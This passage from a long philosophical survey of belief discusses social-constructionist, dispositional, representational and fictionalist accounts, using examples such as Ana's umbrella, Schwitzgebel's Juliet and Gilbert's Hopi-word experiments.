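Searle took standing beliefs to be intrinsic as well. He believed that Bill Clinton was president even when he was not thinking about it, and he required only that such a state could become conscious. But his argument shows only that attitudes cannot all be statuses in the way that twenty-euro notes are money. Those that are not statuses might still be patterns of behaviour, as Dennett thought.

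### Who confers the first status?

A defender of the constitutive claim might answer that believers confer the status on one another, in a circle. Consider a community of two. Ana has beliefs if and only if her brother takes her to have them, and he has beliefs if and only if she takes him to have them. Taking someone to have beliefs is itself a belief, so neither can do it without having beliefs. Let us assume that each of them does it if they can. If A stands for "Ana has beliefs" and B for "her brother has beliefs", the account amounts to this:

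A ↔ B

This is true if they both have beliefs, and equally true if neither does. Similarly, a banknote is worth twenty euros if everyone accepts it and nothing if nobody does, but what people think about the note determines which is the case. For Ana and her brother, what people think is itself in question, so nothing remains to determine whether they have beliefs.

A better answer is that creatures can confer a status without believing anything. Brandom began from what people do to one another. A troop of animals might drive off any member that feeds out of turn, although none of them thinks that it ought to wait. If feeding out of turn can be a kind of offence among such animals, perhaps commitments grew out of this sort of treatment, and beliefs came with them. But it is hard to say why driving an animal off amounts to treating it as an offender, since wolves also drive off bears, which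 have not broken a rule. Brandom did not try to explain norms in non-normative terms, so his account removes the regress of believers only for those willing to leave norms unexplained.

The causal claim does not lead to such a regress, because parents who already have minds shape their children's minds, just as parents who already speak pass on an accent. This leaves the origin of the earliest minds unexplained, but biologists can look for an explanation in which they arose gradually.

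### Infants, wolves and castaways

According to Kusch, a three-year-old ascribes true beliefs as adults do, and a five-year-old ascribes false ones as well. He thought that these children only conform to the practice of ascribing beliefs and do not yet follow it. To follow it, a child must be able to criticise other people's ascriptions and defend her own. He counted a child as a "true believer" only if she can do this and can state the rules, because he held that being a believer and being an ascriber of beliefs are the same status. But a five-year-old who looks for her coat on the hook where she left it surely believes that it is there.

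Kusch's comparison with crowns suggests a better answer. A baby can inherit a throne without understanding monarchy, and adults could likewise confer the status of believer on infants and animals that cannot confer it themselves.

This works only for creatures that somebody knows about. Suppose that a wolf buries some meat and later digs it up, and that no human ever sees or hears of this wolf. If someone must actually confer the status, the wolf never believed that the meat was there. If it is enough that we would have conferred it had we been watching, then the wolf's belief depends on what the wolf does and would do. That is Dennett's view, and the community plays no part in it. Searle later gave another reason for doubt, writing that a tribe could have language without money but not money without language. If beliefs were institutional facts, and all such facts depended on language, no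 animal would have beliefs.

Solitary people are less of a problem. A castaway who grew up among others can still hold herself to what she thought yesterday. Someone alone since birth would be a real test, and here the causal claim is again more plausible. She might have beliefs, just as she would have a voice but no accent, although her beliefs might fit together less well than Ana's.

### Labels that change people

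The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifying people can change them. He called a classification "interactive" if it influences the people it classifies. They may react to the label itself, or to the way others treat them because of it. If they change, the label may no longer fit, and experts may revise it, which may change people again. Hacking called these changes "looping effects".

Curry recounts one of Hacking's examples, in which adults used to call some children fidgety. Twentieth-century clinicians called them hyperactive and put them in bare classrooms with little to excite them. Others later decided that the underlying problem was a lack of attention and tried to help the children concentrate. In 1980 the American manual of mental disorders listed attention deficit disorder with or without hyperactivity. New research failed to support that distinction, so the next edition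 combined the two as ADHD. Hacking suggested that children with this diagnosis may differ from those once called fidgety, because each label brought different treatment.

This history is plausible, but nobody has followed similar children who grew up at the same time without the label, so we cannot say how much of any difference is due to it. Curry's example of IQ has a similar weakness. Over the twentieth century, institutions began to select people by IQ, the public came to see intelligence as what the tests measure, and each generation did better on them. Curry thinks people cultivated the abilities the tests reward, but better schooling might also explain part of the rise.

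Unlike ADHD, belief is something we ascribe to everybody, so there is no group of people without beliefs ascribed to them whom we could compare with the rest. To find out whether ascribing beliefs changes people, we have to look at what happens when someone ascribes a particular belief to a particular person.

### Trimming the bushes

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki hold that this is what ascriptions are mainly for. Zawidzki's *Mindshaping* (2013) is named for the practices by which people make one another's minds more alike, such as imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* quotes a comparison of Quine's that illustrates the idea. He wrote that people who grow up with the same language are like bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different arrangements of twigs inside.

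Peters sets out three arguments for the view. The first is that minds would otherwise be too hard to read. Someone who raises a hand may want to greet a friend, hail a taxi or call a waiter, and each intention could go with countless beliefs. According to Zawidzki, we can interpret people quickly only because they have all learned to act as others expect someone with a given belief to act.

The second argument concerns how people react when an ascription fails. If Ana tells the farmer that it will rain, and an hour later tells him that it will stay dry, he complains instead of just revising his view of what she believes. McGeer and Zawidzki think this makes most sense if ascribing the belief to Ana was a way of holding her to it. McGeer adds that people also hold themselves to beliefs. When Ana says "I think it will rain", she commits herself to acting accordingly, and so helps make it true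 that she believes it.

The third is that false ascriptions can come true. In one of Peters's examples, a devout father wrongly thinks that his young daughter believes in God. He expects her to pray and is pleased when she does. She wants to please him, acts as if she believed, and eventually comes to believe.

This kind of shaping seems strongest for beliefs that mark people as members of a group. Westfall's *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds* discusses Evan Westra's proposal that ordinary people distinguish these "symbolic" beliefs from "epistemic" ones, which respond to evidence and guide everyday action. Ana's belief about the rain is epistemic. Her brother would not call her a hypocrite for leaving her umbrella behind, but he might well do so if she professed his religion but ignored its rules. Westra suggests that such pressure gives people habits that may in time turn the two sorts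 of belief into distinct kinds, even if they began as one.

### From eldest daughters to beliefs

Ron Mallon, in a book of 2016, explained how a social category can turn into something that explains how people behave. Suppose that the people of a village think eldest daughters are good at forecasting the weather, and call them skywatchers. Mallon's account would apply to them like this:

1. The villagers have a term for a category of people, and they associate certain beliefs and evaluations with it.
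2. Most of these are common knowledge, so everyone knows what skywatchers are supposed to be like, and knows that everyone else knows it too.
3. People act on this. Parents teach their eldest daughters to read the clouds, farmers consult them before making hay, and the girls practise because they know what others expect.
4. After a generation, eldest daughters really do forecast better than their sisters. The villagers take this as confirmation and expect even more of them.

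The first two conditions define a social role. Many roles make little difference to anyone, but the later steps make this one matter. By the end, skill, habits of observation and confidence regularly occur together in eldest daughters, and the villagers' expectations keep these traits together. Philosophers call such a group of traits a homeostatic property cluster.

Westfall argues that we can go through the same steps with "belief" in place of "skywatcher":

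1. We have the word "believe", and we associate a good deal with it. Someone who believes that it will rain prepares for rain, says so if she answers honestly, and changes her mind if the evidence changes.
2. All this is common knowledge, as Lewis said of his platitudes.
3. We act on it. If Ana's young nephew says that it will rain and then leaves his paper kite on the lawn, someone asks him whether he really thinks so. He learns to make his words and his actions agree.
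4. As people become more consistent, we can predict them better from their beliefs. We therefore rely on such predictions more, and complain more when they fail.

As a result, what Ana says, does and infers, and what surprises her, would form a cluster. The community would have helped create this cluster, but it would now be in Ana. It could cause her to take an umbrella, and she would keep it if everyone else vanished. Whether it would also be a natural kind is a further question. The argument needs more evidence for its third step. Adults correct children, but it is unclear how much of a child's consistency comes from correction. Some of it might already be there, since an animal that acted at random on what it had learned would not live long.

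The steps also apply to cases we might not want to include, such as astrology. Westfall mentions people who have heard that they are being a "classic libra". If enough people born in October learned to be as diplomatic as astrologers expect, star signs would begin to predict character. Astrologers would then be right about what Librans are like but wrong about why, since the planets would not have caused it. Similarly, we might have made folk psychology's predictions come true by training people to fit them, and it could still be wrong about what goes on inside people.

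None of this supports the constitutive claim, though Curry accepts a version of it on separate grounds. He holds that people had the abilities that make up a high IQ for thousands of years before there were tests, but that high IQs exist only in relation to a practice of ascribing them. Similarly, he thinks a pattern in someone's conduct becomes a mental phenomenon when it has a place in people's practices of interpreting one another. The difference seems slight for IQ, where we can describe the abilities without mentioning the tests. It is larger for belief, because Curry needs to describe how people interpret one another without already counting them as believers.

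### Anger or disappointment

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has applied both kinds of construction to emotion. As Westfall presents her theory, before we apply any concepts we feel only how pleasant or unpleasant our state is, how aroused we are, and what is happening in our bodies. These feelings don't determine which emotion we have. We infer an emotion from them and the situation, usually without noticing, and labelling the feeling as sadness makes it sadness. Barrett compares the feeling to a plant that is a weed in one garden and a flower in another.

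Suppose Ana's brother comes home soaked from his tennis match. His heart is pounding, and he has a tense, unpleasant feeling. He is angry if he takes this to be anger at Ana for telling him to expect sunshine, and disappointed if he takes it to be disappointment at losing his match. The causal part of the theory is that he learned what anger and disappointment are from other people. The constitutive part is that his labelling makes the feeling what it is.

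There is some evidence that people learn these categories. Kusch reports a review by the psychologist James Russell of studies in which people named the emotions in photographs of faces. At least 70% of English speakers agreed on the emotion in 23 of 24 faces. Among the Fore of New Guinea, agreement reached that level for only 6 of 24. This is evidence that cultures classify faces differently, but it does not show that a Fore man and an Englishman feel different things, still less that either creates an emotion by naming it.

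Westfall points out an awkward consequence of the constitutive part. If labelling a feeling as disappointment makes it disappointment, nobody can be wrong about their own emotions. But Ana's brother might slam the door and refuse to speak to her while insisting that he is only disappointed, and we would think that he was angry and had not admitted it to himself. Barrett replies to such worries that it makes no scientific sense to ask whether someone has perceived an emotion accurately, only whether people agree, but this will satisfy few people who have lived with someone like Ana's brother.

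The theory would fit belief even less well. Ana does not label anything while she is asleep. To label herself as believing that it will rain, she would also have to believe something about herself, and that belief would need a label too.

### Can a whole community be wrong?

Westfall solves Barrett's problem by letting the community set the standard. He borrows Brian Epstein's distinction between what sets the conditions for being a certain kind of thing and what meets those conditions. People's practices determine what makes a euro note genuine, but a forgery can still fool everyone. Similarly, a community might determine what counts as anger, and Ana's brother and all his friends might still be wrong to think he is not angry.

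This also means that everyone could be mistaken in thinking that Ana believes it will rain, which answers a question we asked at the start. Suppose she took the umbrella only to return it to her neighbour, and agreed with the farmer about the rain only to be polite. By the community's own standard, she does not believe that it will rain, even if nobody ever finds out. Kusch's formulation, on which something is a belief if people collectively take it to be one, rules out such a mistake.

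A community could hardly be wrong that there is money, but it is less clear whether it could be wrong that there are beliefs. Villagers once agreed about who was a witch, and those women had a real and terrible status. But there were no witches, because the villagers' standard for being a witch included having magical powers, and nobody had them. Whether there are beliefs likewise depends on what our standard for belief includes. If it includes only things we could have trained one another to do, such as speaking and acting consistently, we can be fairly sure that there are beliefs. If it also includes a separate inner cause for each action, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought, there might be no beliefs, even if people have shaped one another for thousands of years.

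Westfall thinks the social account could survive even if Churchland was right about the brain. Beliefs might be quite unlike the neural activity from which we construct them, just as money is quite unlike the paper it consists of. He also allows that Fodor might be right about the brain, in which case psychologists and social scientists might need different notions of belief. This reply is sound if we are asking what social scientists can usefully talk about, but it does not settle which notion Ana's brother has in mind.

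Standards can also be unjust. Kusch held that we grant someone the status of believer largely according to how far they agree with us. Suppose a community of slaveholders adopted a standard by which enslaved people had no beliefs. Epstein's distinction does not help here, because the slaveholders would be applying their own standard correctly. We would naturally say that the enslaved people still had beliefs and that the standard was wrong. Someone who holds the constitutive claim can answer that the enslaved people had the status among themselves. But then they would have beliefs only relative to one community, and most of us want to say that the slaveholders were mistaken.

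### Does shaping minds require reading them?

McGeer and Zawidzki say that shaping minds comes before reading them, and that we can read minds as well as we do only because we have shaped them. Peters argues that shaping and reading depend on each other.

One of Peters's reasons comes from an experiment that Miller and colleagues published in 1975. Some children repeatedly heard that they were tidy, and others that they ought to be. The first group dropped much less litter, and the improvement lasted. The second improved only moderately, and soon littered as much as children who had heard neither message. Other studies found that teachers who were certain that a pupil was gifted influenced that pupil more than less certain teachers did. Peters concludes that an ascription needs "epistemic oomph", meaning that it shapes people best when the speaker is convinced that it is already true and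 the listener notices this. A speaker can be convinced only with some evidence of what the listener is like, and the listener must be able to tell what the speaker believes, so each is reading the other's mind.

The experiment supports only part of this. The researchers decided which children would hear which message, so the difference presumably came from how the message sounded to the children, not from the speakers' own convictions. Tidiness is a trait and not a belief, so a similar experiment in which adults told children that they held a certain belief would be useful. Still, the children had to take the adults to mean what they said, which is a simple kind of mindreading.

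Zawidzki could reply that the children needed to notice only the adults' tone and behaviour, not their beliefs. He would then rely on his argument that reading beliefs is too hard to do without shaping. Cognition and Culture questions that argument with a well-known test. A puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and another puppet moves it to a box. Children pass the test if they say Sally will look in the basket. Zawidzki pointed out that someone might have told Sally about the move, so a child who really understood belief should hesitate before answering. Cognition and Culture objects that this demands too much. We may trust our eyes without ruling out every way they could mislead us, and a child may ascribe a belief to Sally without ruling out every alternative. Peters adds that people can narrow down the possible interpretations in other ways, such as by relying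 on stereotypes, some of which are accurate.

These objections are strong against the claim that shaping comes first, but they do little to weaken Westfall's position, because he assumes only that people regularly shape one another's beliefs. He leaves open whether they must also read them. Ana's brother can work out from the missing umbrella that she expects rain, and then make her more careful about what she believes by teasing her about it whenever the sun shines.

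## Stored representations or dispositions, 2002 to 2026

People train one another to act on what they say, but some still do the opposite. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised by a clever comment when a black student makes it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

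Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent? Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think the answer depends on what her mind has stored. Schwitzgebel thinks that it depends only on how she tends to act, think and feel, and that a plain yes or no would misdescribe her.

### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel set out his general account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), a manuscript he published in 2002. It begins with what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes getting angry over small things and being slow to cool off after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just a matter of matching that stereotype well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is also just a matter of matching a stereotype.

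His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, but the stereotype for Ana's belief includes the same kinds of disposition. Some are behavioural, such as taking the umbrella and telling people that it will rain. Others are what he calls phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have experiences. Ana would feel surprise at a blue sky, and she might silently say "it's going to rain" as she opens the curtains. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that the grass will be wet. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even inward assent is not enough, since people can assent to a sentence they do not really understand.

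Philosophers call Schwitzgebel's account a liberal dispositionalism because it does not describe belief in terms of outward behaviour alone. Ryle had also mentioned feelings, but Schwitzgebel makes experience as important as behaviour. This helps with some of the cases that were difficult for earlier accounts. Ana and her neighbour are both paralysed, but they still differ in what would surprise them. And if Block's machine for looking up replies has no experiences, it lacks a large part of the stereotype of belief, however sensible its replies are.

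People often fail to do what the stereotype leads us to expect. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer any to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel says we excuse such a failure when we expect it only in narrow circumstances. If the guest left, Joe would go to the fridge. Similarly, Ana's teasing does not count against her believing it will rain, because she would stop saying "sunshine" as soon as her brother left the room. But if Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser and does not think Budweiser is a kind of beer, he will depart from the stereotype in many situations, and it is no longer clear what we should say he believes.

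There is no rule for deciding which failures to excuse, so a critic might complain that we could save any ascription by finding enough excuses. Schwitzgebel's rough answer is that we should reject an excuse if allowing it would make the generalisation useless. This leaves a good deal to judgement, but so does deciding whether someone is hot-tempered.

### Juliet, Ben and a nearly honest woman

On this account, Juliet is an in-between case because she matches one part of the stereotype very well and another part badly. Schwitzgebel compares her to Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. We could call Villia honest or not honest for a particular purpose, but a careful answer would mention the exception. Similarly, if we only want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in racial equality. If one black student is advising another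 about whether to take her class, it is fair to say "she doesn't think black people are as smart".

Other philosophers have wanted a definite answer. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet does believe in equality, because they associate belief with responses that are sensitive to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the mental state behind the automatic reactions an "alief". David Hunter's view implies that Juliet believes the opposite of what she says. Darrell Rowbottom's view implies that she switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler's implies that she holds both at once.

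Zimmerman points to how we praise and criticise people. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed and understands the message, but drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. It would be silly to call him ignorant or to argue with him about the bridge, as we would with someone who believed that it was open. Schwitzgebel replies that some other criticisms are fair. We can tell Ben that it was stupid of him to think the bridge was still open, and remind him of the message. We can praise Juliet for how she weighs the evidence, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. These divided reactions are what we should expect if Ben and Juliet are in between believing and not believing.

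This seems to describe our reactions correctly, but it does not explain why Juliet argues one way and grades another. Schwitzgebel's critics think a theory of belief should explain that.

### Mars and the crystalline spheres

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficial because it holds that whether someone has a belief depends only on patterns in behaviour, experience and thought. On a deep account, it also depends on how the mind produces those patterns, so two creatures with the same dispositions could differ in what they believe. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, would count as a believer on a superficial account, but on a deep one we would first have to find out how his mind works.

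Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn defend a deep account of belief, on which to believe something is to store a representation of it. Their main complaint, as Schwitzgebel (2020) reports in *Superficialism about Belief*, is that superficial accounts explain too little. Suppose someone asks Alyssa for the capital of California and she says "Chicago". A superficialist can say that Alyssa believes Chicago is the capital and that people with this belief tend to give this answer, but that explanation is nearly circular. Mandelbaum can say that the question caused her to retrieve a stored representation from memory, and that further processes turned it into speech.

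Schwitzgebel agrees that such an explanation would be better if it were true. But he compares the present state of research to astronomy before Newton, when people could predict where Mars would appear in August but disagreed about what moved it. Some proposed a crystalline sphere, others a vortex or magnetism, and all were wrong. Anyone who had defined a planet as something that rides in a vortex would have had to conclude, once that theory failed, that there were no planets. Schwitzgebel thinks that talk of storing and retrieving representations is probably a similar cartoon, at least for fairly complicated beliefs.

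The comparison supports caution about definitions more than it supports superficialism. After Newton, nobody still thought that a planet is just a light that moves in a certain way. If psychologists found a mechanism as well established as gravitation, it would be odd to insist that it had no bearing on what a belief is. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, prefers stored representations to dispositions, but accepts the risk that research may one day split belief into several states and leave scientists with no use for the general concept. He argues that the evidence does not yet call for this.

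The two sides disagree about people like Juliet. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum would say that a man who sincerely calls women and men equally intelligent, but treats women as less intelligent, has stored both the claim and its denial. On this view, he believes both, and each causes some of his behaviour. This explains his behaviour if we can find the two representations, but only redescribes it if our sole evidence for them is that he talks one way and acts another.

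Mike Roche, a reader of Schwitzgebel's essay, doubted that a person could often have a belief on one account but not on the other, because we would have little reason to think that someone who lacked the pattern of dispositions had stored the representation. Schwitzgebel answered that Mandelbaum sets a low bar for believing, so a person could have a belief with little of the usual pattern. Mrs T may be an example, if the old sentence about McKinley was still in her memory.

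### Hopi words and prison sentences

In 2023 Quilty-Dunn, Mandelbaum and Nicolas Porot revived Fodor's hypothesis of sentence-like representations with evidence from perception, infancy, animal behaviour and social psychology. Mandelbaum has also drawn on experiments about how beliefs form. He and Joseph Bendaña defend a model they call Spinozan, in which we automatically believe whatever we take in and need further effort to reject it. As Westra explains in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, they add that we store beliefs in separate fragments, which would allow someone to hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing.

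The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues published in 1990. People read statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement they learned whether it was true or false, but sometimes a tone sounded and they had to press a button. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the true statements when they had not been interrupted and 58% when they had. For false statements, the interruption lowered the figure from 55% to 35%, and people more often called these statements true. If we first understood a statement and only then accepted or rejected it, the interruption should have disturbed acceptance as much as rejection.

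In 1993, Gilbert's group found a similar effect on decisions. Students read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, and then recommended prison terms. Those who had to search for digits while reading recommended about eleven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. Students who could give the reports their full attention recommended about seven and six years, respectively.

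Later work has cast doubt on the general claim that people accept everything they read, if only for a moment. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found no bias towards "true" for statements that are informative even when false. Learning that "She owns a television" is false, for example, tells us something unusual about the person. In 2022 Marion Vorms and colleagues published a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment that also varied how plausible the statements were. They found no bias towards "true" for implausible statements, which distracted people tended to treat as false instead.

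Even if the original results had held up everywhere, they would not favour storage over dispositions. Something must have remained in the students' heads to affect the sentences they recommended, but dispositionalists accept that dispositions have some basis in the brain. The dispute is over whether having that basis is enough for believing. A person who calls "A monishna is a star" true in a memory test may have no other disposition that goes with believing it. Mandelbaum could say that she has stored a belief, and Schwitzgebel that she has a small fragment of the stereotype. Both would predict the same answer in the test. The experiments bear on how people come to be in such states, and a mechanism that explained many results of this kind would strengthen Mandelbaum's reply to the comparison with Mars.

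### How many beliefs does Ana have about the rain?

If beliefs are stored items, it should make sense to count them. Ana believes that it will rain on Wednesday, that it will rain tomorrow, that there will be some rain this week, and that Wednesday will not be dry. Has she stored four representations, or one from which she can work out the rest?

The usual answer is that she stores a few beliefs and derives the others when she needs them. But we said that she already believed there would be some rain this week, before she had derived anything. If this was true because she could easily have derived it, then most of her beliefs are dispositions and only a few are stored. A defender of storage could insist that she did not yet believe the others and only had the means to form those beliefs, but would then have to say that many ordinary claims about what people believe are wrong.

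Dispositionalists, for their part, need a way to sort Ana's dispositions into beliefs, because the disposition to take an umbrella belongs to all four of these beliefs and to many more. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that they have only two principled ways to do this. They can appeal to the mind's inner organisation, and so give up a superficial account, or to the way people interpret one another. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes already point towards interpretation, since they consist of dispositions that "we" associate with a belief.

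Komorowska-Mach observes in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* that we talk easily about someone's several similar beliefs without asking exactly how many there are. She takes this as a sign that everyday talk does not divide the mind into separate objects. This is modest evidence, since we also talk about clouds without counting them, but it raises the question of what people do commit themselves to when they say that someone believes something.

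### Thinking and believing

Ordinary speakers may not have a single concept of belief. Many American households put up a sign that begins "In this house, we believe" and then lists political and moral claims. Westra points out that the sign would sound half-hearted with "think" in place of "believe". He takes such contrasts as evidence that people have separate concepts of epistemic belief and symbolic belief, the kind that marks someone as a member of a group.

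He contrasts Sally, who thinks her marble is in the basket, with George, a QAnon follower who told a television interviewer during Joe Biden's presidency that Donald Trump was still running the government. If Sally looks in the box, we decide we were wrong about what she thought, whereas if George admitted that Trump was out of office, his friends would call him disloyal.

Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues tested the difference between "thinks" and "believes" in 2021. Participants read about someone who refuses an aspirin, either because it has never worked for her or because her church teaches that prayer cures illness, and then completed the sentence "she ___ that aspirin is not a cure". They chose "thinks" 62% of the time in the first story and "believes" 74% of the time in the second, although the content of the attitude was the same in both. Another team found the same pattern in four of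 the five languages they studied.

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, extended this beyond religion in three studies with about 1,840 American adults. In one of the stories used in the first study, which had 383 participants after exclusions, Adam hears a rumour that his friend John stole from a charity. Adam takes John to be innocent in both versions of the story. In one, he doubts the rumour because it does not fit what he knows of John, and he would accept strong evidence. In the other, he wants to be a loyal friend and would struggle to accept John's guilt whatever the evidence.

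When the attitude came from loyalty or a similar value, the odds that participants would choose "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high. The odds that they would say Adam "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it were about 2.7 times as high. They were also less willing to assign a probability to the attitude. Participants did not judge the loyal characters to be significantly more certain, and the differences remained when the researchers controlled for certainty.

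The next study, with about 720 people, reversed the question. Participants read that Alex had said "I believe that there is alien life on earth" and Blaine had said "I think that there is alien life on earth", or a similar pair of statements. They judged that Blaine would be more willing to change his mind and more interested in evidence and accuracy. In the third study, 740 people guessed which of the two had later done something. They favored Alex more strongly for symbolic acts, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, than for acts that are useful only if the belief is true. The differences were about 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. But on average they thought Alex was more likely than Blaine to have done either kind of act, probably because he sounded more certain.

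The first study is the most convincing. In the second, the researchers told participants that one speaker cared most about evidence and the other about values, and asked which was which. People might find a difference between "think" and "believe" when told to look for one, but not rely on it in daily life. Vesga and colleagues also acknowledge that their studies cannot rule out that people have one concept of belief and think loyalty distorts it.

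Even if people have two concepts, there may not be two kinds of state. Millions of people accepted the story that leading Democrats were running a paedophile ring under a pizza restaurant in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, while others left bad reviews on the restaurant's Google page. Some researchers conclude that most people who accepted the story had something closer to make-believe than to belief. Levy, in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, answers that some reports of such beliefs are insincere, and that the content of the claims explains much of the rest. The new studies do not refute him, because they held content fixed to learn how observers classify attitudes, not what attitudes conspiracy theorists have. Westra is neutral on whether there are two kinds of state. He argues that two concepts would be useful to people either way, since some professed beliefs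 plainly do not guide action as others do.

### "Because she believed it"

Even for plain epistemic beliefs, philosophers disagree about what everyday explanations commit us to. Posłajko's main evidence that people take beliefs to be inner causes is the word "because". The philosopher Frances Egan had compared "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" with "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". We have no obvious reason to think "because" works differently in the two sentences.

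Curry argued in 2018 that someone who says Ana took the umbrella because she believed it would rain is giving Ana's reason and placing what she did among her other dispositions. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, allows that people may mean "because" causally, but only in a loose, practical sense. She follows Ryle, who said that an ordinary person who says honesty does this or that is not claiming that honesty is a thing, and would accept a paraphrase that did not mention it. She also cites research in the Moroccan High Atlas, where people generally explain one another's actions by pointing to conduct or appearance ("he is unshaven") rather than to states of mind.

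Komorowska-Mach takes a position between these. She thinks people suppose there are real causes inside a person but do not divide them into separate beliefs. Before they can speak, infants follow what others have seen and are trying to do. Language then makes us put this fuller understanding into short clauses such as "she believes that it will rain". She compares this to saying "my head hurts because it is windy". The wind is real and causes headaches, but nobody thinks there is an object called windiness. She thinks philosophers have mistaken a grammatical convenience for a theory.

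Posłajko concedes that her description of how we understand one another is better than the one in his book, and that ordinary language does not treat beliefs as solid objects. He still thinks we picture them as states stored in the mind until the right occasion. We may ascribe a belief to someone from what she says and does, but we then infer that something inside her caused it. He admits that this habit may be peculiar to Western culture. If so, he adds, people elsewhere predict one another well without positing inner causes, which weakens the argument that beliefs must be real because positing them works.

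Posłajko also asks his opponents for a good model of a "because" that is not causal. Brice Bantegnie had offered "7 is a prime number because it is divisible only by 1 and itself". Posłajko objects that 7 could not have failed to be prime, whereas Ana might have expected rain and left the umbrella behind. The objection is fair, but Ryle's brittle glass is a better example than Bantegnie's, since brittle glass need not break. Posłajko could reply that most of us assume something in the glass's makeup accounts for its brittleness. This would support the claim that we expect an inner basis for what Ana does, which Komorowska-Mach accepts, but not the claim that we expect a separate basis for each belief.

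Komorowska-Mach thinks that experiments might one day settle what people assume, but that ordinary surveys would impose a philosopher's way of thinking on respondents. Researchers might do better with an indirect question. They could describe Ana's two reasons for taking the umbrella, the rain and her promise to the neighbour, and ask whether there must be a fact about which one she acted on, even if nothing in her conduct could reveal it. If most people said yes, Posłajko's reading would have much better support than it gets from the word "because".

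## Beliefs as useful fictions, or as existing but not real, 2007 to 2026

When we say that someone did something "because she believed it", we may be supposing that a separate inner state lies behind the action. If we are, and there are no such states, much of our everyday talk is mistaken. Churchland expected us to give up that talk eventually. Since 2007 several philosophers have taken his criticisms seriously but looked for a way to keep talking as before. Fictionalists compare "Ana believes that it will rain" with "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is proper to say although it is literally false. Posłajko thinks that what we say about Ana is true and that her belief exists, but denies that it is real.

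### According to folk psychology

In *Mental Fictionalism* (2007), Wallace imagines a metaphysician, Moe, who accepts only the entities that his best theory of the world requires and finds the case for eliminativism persuasive. But he still says things like "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge", and he does not want to stop. Wallace offers him a solution that philosophers had already tried on numbers. We can read "2 + 2 = 4" as short for "In the mathematical fiction, 2 + 2 = 4", which can be true even if there are no numbers. We can add a similar unspoken preface to remarks about the mind. Ana's brother would then mean "According to folk psychology, Ana believes that it will rain", which could be true even if there are no beliefs.

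Anyone who wonders what is true of Holmes can look in Conan Doyle's books, but folk psychology has no authorised text, and people disagree about what goes on in one another's heads. Wallace answers that the eliminativists and realists she has in mind both take folk psychology to be a theory, and that we can treat a theory as a story about how things are. Oral myths are also fictions, and they need no book. This is fair, but folk psychology also differs from the Holmes stories in that none of its principles mentions Ana, so the preface has to include some facts about her. Given that she heard the forecast and took the umbrella, folk psychology implies that she believes it will rain.

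A "hermeneutic" fictionalist holds that we already speak in this way, and a "revolutionary" one that we do not but should. The hermeneutic claim is about usage, and how people answer simple questions seems to count against it. If someone says that Barb has Bob on a tight leash and we ask whether there is really a leash, the speaker will say no. But if we ask Ana's brother whether she really believes that it will rain, he will say yes. This does not settle the matter, because people would also say that the sun really sets at 7:52, though few of them think that it moves round the earth. The revolutionary avoids the question about usage, but has to persuade people to mean something new by words that already serve them well.

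### Notes, maps and the Italian boot

Other fictionalists do without the preface and treat belief talk as pretence. When children pretend that tree stumps are bears, a stump behind a bush counts as a bear in the game, even if no child has noticed it. The children make up the rule, but where the bears are depends on where the stumps are. Ascribing beliefs might be a similar game, with people in place of stumps. Under its rules, someone who hears a forecast of rain and then takes an umbrella normally counts as having an inner state about rain. On this view, Ana's brother is playing the game when he says what she believes, but he can still be wrong, just as a child can be wrong about where the bears are.

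People can use such games to convey facts. Kendall Walton, whose work on make-believe has influenced many fictionalists, pointed out that we can tell someone where Crotone is by saying it is on the arch of the Italian boot. The boot matters here only as a way to describe the town's location.

Adam Toon develops this idea in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He holds that when we talk about inner states, we use a metaphor drawn from outer things that carry information, such as notes and maps. Suppose Ana had written "rain on Wednesday" on a slip of paper and stuck it to the front door. We know how someone who relies on such a note tends to behave. When we say that she believes it will rain, we speak as if she had a note like that inside her, and so convey that she will behave in much the same way. The metaphor suits standing beliefs well, since the note stays on the door while Ana sleeps, and its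 wording does not change when she tells her brother to expect sunshine. Jones, in Sellars's story, also modelled thoughts on something public, but unlike Toon he concluded that something like speech really goes on inside people.

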